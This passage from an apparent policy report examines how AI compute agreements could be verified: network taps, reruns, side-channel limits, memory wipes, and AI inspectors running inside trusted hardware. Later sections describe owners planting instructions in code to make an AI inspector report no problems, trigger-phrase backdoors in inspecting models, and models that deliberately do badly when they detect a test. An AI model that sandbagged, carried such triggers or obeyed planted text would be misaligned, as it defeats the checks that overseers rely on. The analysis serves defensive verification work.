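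The best remedy is to make reruns exact. Cankaya says the prover would need to record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. He has reproduced a calculation exactly with a model of 4 billion weights, using software he has not yet optimized for speed. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives repeatable results for its much larger V4 model, apparently with little loss of speed.

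### Side channels

Even exact reruns check only the data that passes through the gateway. A prover could avoid the taps by collecting the results of hidden work through a side channel, which is an unintended way for information to leave a computer, such as radio waves, sound or small changes in power use.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reviews what researchers have achieved with such channels. In one experiment, ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. In another, purpose-built equipment used sound to send 17 million bits per second through about 6 centimeters of steel.

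A law of information theory limits how much any of these channels can carry:

*C* = *B* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies available and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal compared with the noise. A defender can weaken the signal, add noise or do both. To limit a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

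MIRI combines several defenses to achieve this. Metal enclosures around groups of racks block radio waves, and transmitters inside broadcast random radio noise. Sensors given the noise pattern subtract it to detect any other signal. Filters remove unwanted signals from the power cables, and gaps in solid structures and in the cooling water interrupt sound. Inspectors also take apart a random sample of machines to look for hidden transmitters.

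Defenders have better odds here than in ordinary computer security, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement can't risk being caught even once, whereas a thief can keep trying to steal a secret until one attempt works. MIRI expects these defenses could limit hidden traffic to a few kilobits per second. It bases this on a three-week study and recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on it.

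### What could leak at 5 kilobits per second

At 5,000 bits per second, a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 50 years to leak. About 54 megabytes could leak in a day.

| Secret | Approximate size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | A twentieth of a second |
| A 100-page report in plain text | 300 kilobytes | 8 minutes |
| The code of a fairly large program | 54 megabytes | 1 day |
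| A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
| A frontier model | 1 terabyte | 50 years |

This limit protects large files, such as the weights of a frontier model or a collection of training data, but not passwords, keys, military plans or the description of a better algorithm. If a state secretly used a monitored site for AI research, its most valuable result might fit on a few pages and so be unprotected.

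The tolerable amount of leakage also depends on who receives it. A verifier may accept a possible leak of a few kilobits per second from the prover's own chips to the prover. The prover can't accept the same leak from the rerun facility to the verifier, because the facility handles the prover's secrets. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter there.

The total leak rate also grows with the size of the site. In MIRI's example, one enclosure surrounds eight racks with a total of 576 chips, so a site with 100,000 chips would need about 174 enclosures. If each leaked 5 kilobits per second, a terabyte could leave the site in about 106 days, compared with 50 years for a single enclosure. The verifier would therefore also need defenses around the whole building.

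### Wiping the memory

A prover that cannot get a hidden model out of the data center might keep it there and use it. Wiping the memory of every machine from time to time would destroy the model and the progress of any secret training run. In *Memory Wipes*, Amodo, an engineering company in Sheffield, England, describes its early test of this method.

1. The verifier sends a random starting number. The prover's machine uses it to calculate a very long series of numbers and overwrites its memory with them.
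2. The verifier asks for the numbers at random positions and allows a millisecond for each answer.
3. The verifier calculates the correct numbers separately and compares them.

A cheat who kept a hidden model would not have room for the whole series and would have to recalculate the missing numbers on request. Each number depends on many others. In Amodo's test, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, but rebuilding one missing number would take at least 65,536.

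Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. Amodo then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping the working memory of a newer Nvidia server, the GB200 tray, would take about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would therefore use about 3% of the site's computing time. Wiping the disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged only about 160 over a full terabyte.

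These times come from a corrected analysis, because Amodo's original post left out part of a security requirement. Some problems remain. The machines have to be wiped at the same moment, or a cheat could move the model from one to another. The operating system and drivers also need some memory that the process can't overwrite, which Amodo hopes to keep below 1 gigabyte. If 1 gigabyte remained in each server, a site with 100,000 chips, four to a server, would have 25 terabytes left over, enough for 12 copies of a 2-terabyte model if a cheat could use all of it.

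A cheat could also try to bring the model back in by disguising it as customer documents. The gateway would record the incoming data, but the current design does not limit the messages hidden in it.

### Training, and training across several sites

The system works best for inference, because a few hundred chips can run a copy of a frontier model by themselves, so only requests, answers and occasional files have to cross the taps. In training, chips exchange results across the whole cluster, so the verifier has to treat the cluster as one unit or tap the much faster links inside it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects taps on those links to record only random samples, because there would be too much traffic to store.

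Rerunning training is also slow. If one step of a training run occupies 64,000 chips for ten seconds, a facility with 200 similar chips would need almost an hour to repeat it. At that rate, 3,000 steps would take about 110 days. The facility would have to check small pieces of many steps instead, such as the work of a few chips.

When a developer trains one model across several sites, some of these exchanges leave the building through the gateways. If two sites exchanged 2-terabyte updates to a trillion-weight model once a minute, each would send about 1,050 petabytes a year. That is nearly as much as Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately high estimate of 1,260 petabytes for all the answers from 100,000 chips.

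The verifier would also need matching records from both sites to rerun a step, since each site's result depends on what the other sent. If the sites are in different countries, both governments would have to admit the inspectors. The gateway holds data for 10 to 100 milliseconds to disguise its timing. This delay would hardly matter for a run that exchanged results once a minute, but it would slow one that exchanged them several times a second.

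### Fitting the system to existing data centers

Owners could add taps at the edge of a site without changing the AI chips. Cankaya estimates that 200,000 chips serving customers would send about 600 gigabits per second out of the site, which a handful of fast optical links could carry.

Taps are harder to install inside the building. Many chips in the same rack communicate over copper cables, and a glass splitter can't copy their signals. Tapping copper would require help from the equipment's manufacturers and at least a year of preparation before production. Some existing optical links would need new transmitters and receivers, because a splitter would leave their signal too weak. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, so a developer could complete a frontier training run inside one group without sending any data through a tap between groups.

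Ordinary operations are another obstacle, because administrators' logins, software updates and fault reports travel over the same cables as customers' requests. Someone could hide a message in any traffic that the rerun facility cannot reproduce. Cankaya would therefore like the facility to be able to account for almost everything that leaves the site, and asks other engineers how feasible this is.

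### Cost and readiness

The published estimates are low compared with the price of a data center, but they mostly cover materials.

| Part of the system | Estimated cost | What engineers have built or tested | What exists only as a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the site | $885,000 for 200,000 chips, or about 0.01% of the site's cost | Similar taps at stock exchanges; a device that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits per second | The complete gateway |
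| Taps inside the site | 0.2–1.5% of the site's cost for links between AI chips, and 0.3–0.5% for links to storage | Optical splitters for ordinary networks | Sampling on the fastest links |
| Storage of records | €22.5 million for a year of answers from 100,000 chips | Ordinary hard drives | Ways to store much less |
| Side-channel defenses | $35,000–150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1–0.5% of their cost | Separate filters, enclosures and noise-canceling radios | The combined defenses |
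| Rerun facility | No separate figure; the goal for the whole system is under 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally under 1% | Exact reruns with a small model | Three clusters that check each other |
| Memory wiping | 43 minutes of lost time, or more than 24 hours with disks | A Raspberry Pi, and speed measurements on one server | A wipe of a whole site |

Guards and inspections would add to these costs. MIRI assumes a rack costs $4 million, so an inspection that destroyed ten would cost $40 million.

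The gateway as a whole is less ready for use than its parts. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second, far below the speed of a single data center link. They expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports measurements of how fast different kinds of processors can hash traffic. Amodo is also building a pilot that combines taps and reruns on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

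Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the algorithms for reruns have advanced significantly, but that Amodo considers the field's work on the security of the rerun computers, the safe installation of taps and physical security "not on track". Nobody had begun attacking a rerun system to find its weaknesses.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is preparing a test with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be public even if the defenses fail. The test will not settle whether the gateway works, because Lucid's first version relies on trusted execution environments and records summaries of the traffic instead of hashing all of it. Lucid says nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

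Very few people are working on this. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton, the head of Amodo, estimated in August 2026 that the field had about 15 full-time engineers and had spent less than £15 million. Amodo would benefit from the government support that the article requests, but even if the field had spent several times Milton's estimate, the total would be tiny compared with the cost of a single gigawatt data center.

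## Using an AI as the inspector

Rerunning a sample of recorded calculations can confirm that a data center did the calculations its owner declared, but not what they were for. A verifier may need to know whether a program trains a new model or only tests an old one, or whether people approved the experiments that AI systems ran. Someone has to read the code to find out, but owners don't want rivals to read it.

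Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having an AI do the inspection. It would read a project's code and commands inside the data center and release only a short report, or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the project obeys the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative and give it one paragraph. Most of the detail comes from researchers in privacy and computer security, who want organizations to be able to answer questions about each other's private data.

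Human inspectors could do the same reading. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could be reviewing developers' code within one to two years, and do not think it would be technically difficult. But people remember what they read. An engineer who reviews a training program may leave with its best idea, which no treaty can make her forget and which she might reveal by accident. The two sides can erase an AI inspector as soon as it has answered.

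A human inspector still has some advantages over an AI on an isolated computer, which sees only the files it receives. A person walking through the building may notice a locked room or a nervous technician.

### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check objects they were not allowed to see. Under New START, they counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid the details, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023).

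Checking what a warhead is made of is harder, because any useful radiation measurement reveals something about the design. An information barrier is equipment that takes the secret measurement, compares it with a public threshold and displays only the result of the comparison. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes a green light for a match and a red one for a mismatch. If the threshold is 500 grams of plutonium, a green light shows that the object contains at least that much, but not whether it contains 600 grams or 3 kilograms.

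American scientists demonstrated such a barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory on August 16, 2000. Russia was going to store up to 34 tons of plutonium at Mayak, and the US Congress wanted assurance that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons. Russia considered its mass and composition secret. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes how the scientists tested the barrier on a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon.

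1. The scientists set six tests. The object had to contain plutonium, at least 500 grams of it, in the mixture used for weapons. The plutonium also had to date from before 1997, be metal and not oxide, and have a symmetrical shape.
2. They measured two unclassified samples with the barrier open, so that the visitors could see the equipment working.
3. They closed the barrier and measured the pit. The display showed only whether it had passed each test.
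4. The Russians chose one of the unclassified samples, and the scientists measured it again with the barrier closed to show that the answers were consistent.
5. The scientists showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to open the barrier.

The pit's measurement released only six yes-or-no answers. An AI inspection could also use known samples, as the pit's measurement did. Both sides would prepare imitation projects, including some that break the rules, and the AI would examine them before and after the secret project.

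A barrier creates a new problem because both sides have to trust it. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes work from 2010 to 2015 on a barrier that checks only whether the ratio of two kinds of plutonium is above a threshold. Even for this one check, much of the effort went into making equipment that both countries could trust.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) explains that digital chips contain millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to check. The researchers instead built a barrier from about 500 ordinary electronic components, each roughly a centimeter in size. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal that could contain secrets. The device could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

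An AI inspector's hardware and software are both hard to check. A single H100 chip has 80 billion transistors, and the inspector's judgment depends on billions of weights that nobody can read like a circuit diagram.

### An inspection, step by step

If the verifier doubts the declaration for the sample site's June training run, an inspection could run in a trusted execution environment, so that the owner cannot interfere with it.

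1. Agree on the questions. Both sides sign the exact wording, the possible answers and a limit on how many questions the verifier may ask.
2. Agree on the model and its code. Each side gets a copy of the model, its instructions and the program that controls it, and tries them on imitation projects. Each also calculates the program's hash.
3. Load the inspector. The owner's staff put it in the trusted execution environment of a computer that stays inside the data center and has no internet connection.
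4. Confirm what is running. The verifier sends the processor a new random number. The processor hashes the program it has loaded and signs the hash and the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with its own.
5. Hand over the material. The owner supplies code, logs and commands. The computer checks them against the hashes that the verifier has held since June.
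6. Examine it. The model searches the files, opens the ones it needs and works out an answer.
7. Release a signed answer. A separate, very simple program lets out only "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and always at a time fixed in advance.
8. Wipe the machine. Staff from both sides watch as the owner cuts the power and erases or destroys the drives.

The confirmation in step 4 is called remote attestation. The random number stops the machine from reusing a reply from when it was still running the right program. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe or its answers are correct.

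To check the whole system this way, both sides need everything that runs on it. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that, in practice, this limits the choice to models with public weights. A company is unlikely to give its best secret model to a rival government for testing, so the inspector may be less capable than the systems it examines.

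Shumailov and colleagues also require the model to be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one job to the next. The protections on H100 and H200 chips do not guarantee this, so operators have to switch the machines off and on between jobs. If the computer never leaves the owner's site, any leftover data is mostly the owner's own. The verifier has more reason to insist on clearing the machine if it also supplied something secret, such as test questions.

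### The prototypes

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested whether an AI could inspect code it was not allowed to reveal. Rowstron, who works at the British government research agency ARIA, collected 21 computer science papers with published code and treated the code as secret. An AI working for the verifier read each paper and broke broad questions into narrow ones. The inspecting AI could list, search and open the files but answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

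Two of the questions were whether the code did what the paper described and whether it had produced the paper's results. With the right paper, the verdict was yes in 37 of 42 cases, and the other five verdicts seemed correct when a person checked them. Rowstron then gave the verifier's AI the wrong paper, chosen at random, and all 42 verdicts were no. In an audit of Rowstron's own project, the system found that the draft paper described limits on questions, but the code did not yet have those limits.

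It also made at least one serious mistake, judging a project complete when another AI with full access found that the source files were empty shells. The second AI disagreed with 11 of the 105 verdicts. Both AIs used Google's Gemini models, so they may have shared mistakes that the comparison could not reveal.

The experiment hardly tested secrecy. Rowstron's computer had no suitable trusted execution environment, so he simulated one. The inspecting model ran on Google's servers, which received the code it read. He discusses how an owner might deceive the inspector but did not test this. The 21 projects came from academics who had already published their code and had no reason to cheat.

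*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used a real trusted execution environment to test AI models. The developer wants to keep a model's weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass. Both send their material, encrypted, to the protected machine, which runs the test and publishes a score along with hashes of the model and the test. A verifier could use this to check that a declared model scores below an agreed level on a test of hacking skill.

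The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on three tests of 500 prompts each. On a general knowledge test, the model got 51.4% right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. The prototype produced fewer than two tokens a second, while the AI chip produced 202. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times matches its results for ordinary processors without the protected environment. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in protection to bring the extra cost down to about five times.

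The researchers did not test the method with a dishonest developer. The hash would expose a developer that submitted a different model from the one it had declared, but not one that had trained the declared model to do badly on purpose when it detects a test.

A more recent open-source prototype focuses on how two sides agree on what the inspector may do. Together they write and sign a plan made up of instructions for an AI model and short pieces of ordinary code. The protected machine runs only what is in the plan. In one example, a user uploads private chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of them concern work. The machine checks that the question is allowed, sorts the messages and releases only totals. The demonstration is not secure, because anyone can log in as both parties and see both sets of data.

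| Prototype | Where it ran | What it may release | Time or cost | Test against a dishonest prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowstron | A simulated protected environment, with the model on Google's servers | One of four answers per question, for about 40 questions per session | 20 to 85 minutes per project | None |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A real protected environment without AI chips | One overall score per test | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | None |
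| The signed-plan prototype | A real protected environment | Whatever both sides agreed in the plan | No figures reported | None |

All three limit what the inspector can release, which is necessary because a trusted execution environment does not stop a model from putting a secret in its answer. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, found that models in such environments can leak private data word for word or in paraphrase. They trained a model to resist this and added a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. Leakage became negligible, even when questioners knew how the defense worked, and the model's scores on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

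That is useful for a hospital that needs answers in full sentences. Two rival states would be safer with a fixed set of possible answers, because they can calculate the most information those answers could reveal, even if they don't trust the model.

### A question precise enough to answer

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a verdict on whether a site is "creating new destabilizing models", but an AI inspector could not reliably give one. The verdict depends on what rivals fear, how far behind they are and what the owner plans to do with the model. Little of this is in the code, so two honest inspectors could read the same files and disagree.

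In Rowstron's tests, the verifier's AI answered vague questions inconsistently. Three of them asked whether the code seemed complete, whether an average programmer would call it production quality, and whether its encryption was implemented correctly. The answers should not have depended on which paper the AI had read, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron switched the papers. The AI did correctly answer no every time it was asked whether the code matched the wrong paper.

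A better question for the sample site would be:

> Do the records that the owner committed to before July 1 contain any chain of jobs that changed a model's weights and used more than 10²⁶ operations in total?

It needs four definitions.

- Two jobs belong to the same chain if one starts from weights that the other produced. Otherwise an owner could divide a large run into ten small ones.
- An operation is one addition or one multiplication, in any number format.
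- The total includes every job in the chain, whatever month it ran in.
- The answer is "cannot tell" if records are missing for more than 1% of the site's chip-hours.

The third definition matters at the sample site, where the June run used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If it continued at the same speed, it would use another 6.8 × 10²⁵ in July. The answer for either month alone would be "no", although the run would have used more than 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations by the end of July.

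Even this wording has a problem, because a minor update to an old model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would count as a violation. The two sides could exempt updates to models on an agreed list. But if the owner could add to the list freely, it could register a half-trained model every month and restart the count from zero. The two sides would have to close that loophole too, ideally by testing the wording on imitation projects designed to exploit it.

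Other worries can become factual questions in the same way. For automated research, the verifier could check whether AI systems used more than 1% of the site's chip-hours on jobs that no person had approved. The two governments would still have to judge whether the answers together indicated a danger.

### Mistakes and appeals

An AI inspector can answer even a clear question incorrectly. If the verifier asks eight questions a month at each of 50 sites, and the inspector wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its answers, there would be four false accusations a month.

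The signed-plan prototype lets an owner appeal if they think the AI has misunderstood something. The owner can supply more context or propose a second question that would settle the matter. For example, a log might seem to mention a forbidden model when the name belongs to an internal office tool. The appeal runs on the same protected machine, so the owner does not have to show the evidence to the verifier.

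A dishonest owner could keep appealing, adjusting the evidence each time, until an appeal succeeds. The prototype's designers therefore propose a public log of every appeal, including those that fail. A cheat would probably leave a long series of failed appeals, unlike an honest owner, who would have an occasional successful correction.

### What 200 answers can reveal

If each answer has *k* possible values, then *n* answers can reveal at most

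*n* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*) bits.

Two hundred yes-or-no answers can carry at most 200 bits, as much as 25 letters of plain text. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take 40 billion inspections. The limit holds even if the verifier has tampered with the model, as long as nothing else gets out.

But 200 well-chosen bits can be very valuable. Suppose a rival knows only that a secret training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. If it repeatedly asks whether the figure is in the upper half of the remaining range, ten answers would give the figure to within 1%. Ten answers could also show which of 1,000 possible research ideas a company had found to work, and 128 could reveal a common type of encryption key.

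Rowstron limits how much the answers can reveal by allowing only about 40 questions per session. Each answer is one of four options and carries two bits, so a session can reveal up to 80 bits. He concludes that nobody could reconstruct a 256-bit key this way. That is right for one session, but four sessions could reveal 320 bits. A 128-bit key could be at risk after one session. If a verifier learned 80 of its bits, a computer testing a billion keys a second could try all the remaining possibilities in a little over three days.

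The budget therefore has to cover all inspections of the same owner over a year or more. Eight questions a month, each with three possible answers, would come to about 152 bits a year. Legitimate inspections may need a larger budget than expected, since seven of Rowstron's 21 audits took more than 40 questions in total.

The timing of an answer can also carry information. If a tampered inspector could reply at any second within a 20-minute period, the choice would reveal about ten more bits, several times as much as the answer itself. The answer should therefore come at a fixed time, a precaution that Rowstron suggests but did not implement.

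The content of the questions matters as much as their number. If the verifier may ask only whether statements in the declaration are true, an honest owner reveals almost nothing beyond the declaration, which the verifier has already read. The answer to a question such as "Did the company stop using this training method?" would give a competitor new information. Rowstron notes that the design could let the owner approve each question before the AI sees it. A treaty would then need a rule for refusals, because otherwise the owner could reject every question that might expose a violation.

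### Misleading material

The owner decides how its files are written and organized, and may use them to deceive the inspector. It could give a forbidden program an innocent name, leave out a log, or hide instructions in the code for the AI to report no problems. Checking the files against the earlier hashes catches substitutions and omissions, but not text that was there from the start.

Rowstron does not think anyone can keep planted instructions away from the AI inspector, because it has to read the files. He relies on deterrence instead. The owner has to lock its files before the inspection begins, and both machines sign a record of everything the AI reads. An owner who plants instructions therefore leaves evidence of the attempt.

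That might be enough for a company that fears a lawsuit. It is weaker against a government that expects a decisive lead in AI, especially because only the inspected party can decrypt the detailed record in Rowstron's design. A treaty could require both sides' keys to open the record, or have a third country keep a sealed copy.

A public model is easier to deceive because the owner can run its own copy and try thousands of planted texts in private until one works. Approving several models and choosing one at random after the owner has committed to its files would partly solve this. A trick that works on three out of ten models has a 30% chance of fooling the one selected. If two different randomly chosen models must both clear the site, the chance of fooling both is about 7%.

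Each side could also add a secret filter that looks for planted instructions. The owner cannot practice against a filter it has never seen. The filter would need the same limits on its output as the inspector, because it reads the same secrets.

### Tampering with the model

Whoever trains a model can teach it to give a particular answer whenever its input contains a certain phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find this trigger. An owner that supplied the inspecting model could put the phrase in its own code and pass every inspection, and a verifier that supplied the model could make it falsely report violations by innocent owners. Shumailov and colleagues assume that experts will vet the model beforehand, but they accept that checking how models behave remains a challenge.

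Each side could instead supply one model. Both models would examine the same files without access to each other's answers. A trigger hidden in one would not affect the other.

They would then need a rule for disagreements. If one report of a violation were enough, the verifier could use its model to accuse anyone, but if both models had to report it, the owner could use its own model to block every accusation. A fairer rule would be to record a disagreement as "cannot tell" and then ask a narrower question or bring in a model from a neutral country. Disagreements should also count against the question budget, for the same reason that the rerun facility has to limit them.

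Two models can still make the same mistake. Developers train them on much of the same public text, so a disguise that works on one may also work on the other. The imitation projects can help measure this. If both models miss the same planted violations, the second adds little protection.

### Compromised hardware

Attestation depends on the company that made the processor. Duddu and He assume that all parties trust the manufacturer, and they leave side-channel attacks out of their threat model. Two rival states may not be able to trust the manufacturer or rule out such attacks. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so China would have to believe that the US government had not obtained a signing key or ordered one of them to sign a false report.

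Running the same inspection on several kinds of hardware makes a false verdict less likely, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also makes a leak of secrets more likely. If three machines each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised and could agree on a false verdict is about one in 8,000. The chance that at least one is compromised and could leak the owner's code is 14%.

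The owner can reduce this second risk by making sure a compromised machine cannot send anything out. The owner could give the machines the same defenses against side channels as the racks, keep them off every network and never move them off the site. Every answer would leave through one small device that can pass on only the agreed values. Unlike the inspector, which has to be complicated, this device can be simple. Engineers could build it from a few hundred large components, as Kowitt and colleagues did for warheads, and both sides could X-ray every part.

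## Responding to a suspicious finding

Even a well-built inspection system will sometimes report a violation at a site that obeyed the rules. Before responding, a government needs to know how likely it is that the site cheated, and that probability can be much lower than the accuracy of the check suggests.

### How much an alarm proves

Suppose 2% of sites are cheating, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. Out of 1,000 sites, 20 are cheating, and the check flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 honest sites. Only 18 of the 67 flagged sites, or about 27%, are cheating.

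A second check of the same quality would flag about 16 of the 18 cheats but only two or three of the 49 honest sites, so a site that failed both checks would be about 87% likely to be cheating. A government that bombed sites after one failed check would hit an honest one almost three times out of four, and it would still do so about one time in eight if it waited for a second failed check.

The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. Suppose half the false alarms come from something permanent, such as an unusual cooling system, that would set off the second check too. The chance that a site failing both checks is cheating would then be only 39%. The second check should therefore use a different method, and preferably different people.

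If a site passes the second check, the chance that it is cheating is still 3.7%, nearly twice the original 2%, so the verifier should look at it more closely the following month.

RTVI's *Американский Think Tank* summarizes a paper by the political scientist Nathan Orlando that describes two nuclear false alarms. On October 5, 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, but the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. In 1983, a Soviet warning system alerted an officer, Stanislav Petrov, to five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would use far more, and did not pass on the warning. An inspector can similarly ask whether a state that wanted to cheat would do it in the way the evidence suggests.

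How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If an action prevents harm *B* at a cheating site and causes harm *C* at an honest one, it is worth taking when the chance of cheating is above

*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If a short pause does a tenth as much harm at an honest site as it prevents at a cheating one, the threshold is about 9%, and one alarm is enough. If a missile strike does nine times as much harm at an honest site as it prevents at a cheating one, the threshold is 90%, and even two alarms are not enough.

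### A sequence of responses

An agreement could set out the responses in advance, starting with those that do the least harm if the alarm is false. The parties would move to the next step only if serious doubt remained. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Deadline, in days after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | The verifier tests new records and uses a different method | 2 |
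| Ask for an explanation | Engineers from both sides talk in private | 5 |
| Inspect on short notice | Inspectors count chips, examine machines and interview staff | 9 |
| Pause the workload | The owner saves the run and stops the suspect cluster | 10 |
| Consult at political level | Senior officials try to settle the dispute | 24 |
| Impose penalties | Other states begin sanctions | 54 |

Many alarms will probably be resolved at the second step, because a new software version or a mislabeled log can make an honest owner's record fail the check. The owner should have to support its explanation with records whose hashes the verifier already holds, because otherwise it could make up an explanation.

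Short notice helps most in checking whether chips are missing. It helps less in checking software, because an owner can change that before any inspector arrives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, includes challenge inspections among the ways to find unreported chips. In arms control, a challenge inspection is usually one that a state demands at a suspected site in another state, even if that state never declared the site.

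A pause should cover only the suspect work. At the sample site with 96,000 chips, the owner could stop the 64,000-chip training cluster and keep serving customers. At $30,000 per chip and a working life of four years, an idle cluster would cost the owner about $1.3 million a day. If the verifier had to cover that cost when the suspicion proved wrong, it would have less reason to make accusations just to slow a rival.

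Political consultation needs a deadline because without one it can last for years. In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that appeared to break the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. The treaty had created a commission for such disputes, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989. The United States could wait because the radar was still under construction and posed little immediate danger.

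Penalties are the weakest step when the accused state is a superpower. The draft treaty relies on economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the forbidden project. The United States and China could each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that great powers would lose little materially by breaking an agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

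### How much time a rival may have

The whole sequence takes less than two months, which may be too slow if AI research is automated. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Abecassis has argued such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, while they say most projections give months to years. The gap may be smaller than that, because the later draft treaty, which Abecassis co-wrote, also gives "months or a few years".

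Suppose automated research runs at ten times the normal pace. If the accused state kept working until the political talks ended on day 24, it would make eight months of normal progress. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give the nearest Chinese company about six months to catch up, so if the United States were the accused state, it could more than double its lead before the talks ended. The pause therefore has to come before the political talks.

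Time also passes before the alarm. If the owner starts forbidden work on June 1 and the verifier checks the records at the end of the month, the work could continue for 40 days before a pause, long enough for 13 months of progress at the faster pace. Weekly checks would cut this to 17 days, or less than six months of progress.

If superintelligence took only two weeks to develop, even weekly checks would be too slow. Inspectors would have to check every day and pause a site after its first alarm. With 49 honest sites and a 5% false-alarm rate, this would cause about 890 needless pauses a year. Cutting that to about 18 a year would require a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. No one has shown that inspectors can achieve that rate while still catching most cheats.

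### Whether states can draw a usable red line

A response sequence depends on both sides knowing what counts as a violation. Without an agreement, a state that relies on threats has to set its own red line and persuade its rival not to cross it. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence to succeed.

1. The rival cannot do what the state fears without crossing the line.
2. The state can observe whether the rival has crossed it.
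3. The state can communicate clearly where the line is.
4. The state is believed to be capable of carrying out its threat.
5. The state is believed to be willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival could gain.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

The last four concern whether sabotage can deter at all. The dispute over red lines is mainly about the first three.

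Hendrycks suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to react, so a rival would have to monitor extremely closely and respond very quickly. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack.

Drawing the line earlier, at the development of models capable of such research, creates other problems. A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended this. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training with better software tools. A foreign government relying on spies would know even less about what the model can do.

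MIRI also finds a circular argument in MAIM. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state might therefore have to threaten things other than dangerous AI projects until its rival let inspectors in. That would be blackmail, which governments have good reasons to resist.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by noting that laws often use terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior. States could start with an ambiguous line and clarify it through regular talks, although a term as vague as "AGI" would not help. If the talks failed, a state could use mild sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far. Inspections could also let states enforce earlier lines, which would leave more time to react.

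This reply deals better with the third condition than with the second. A threat can be vague about how destructive a cyberattack must be because everyone will notice a blackout, but nobody outside a data center may notice when its AI systems start working without supervision. A court can decide what is "reasonable" in a particular case, whereas the United States and China have no judge they both accept. Mild sabotage is a poor way to send a message if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault or a criminal attack.

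MIRI would instead set limits on things that are easier to see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring above 10²², and forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only 18 days to reach 10²².

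Drawing the line so early would require a large sacrifice. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow, and the sample site's June run was 66 times over the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous models would still be far easier than containing them afterward, when governments would have to monitor even small clusters. A government that considers such models unlikely would mainly see the benefits it was giving up.

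### Talks between the United States and China

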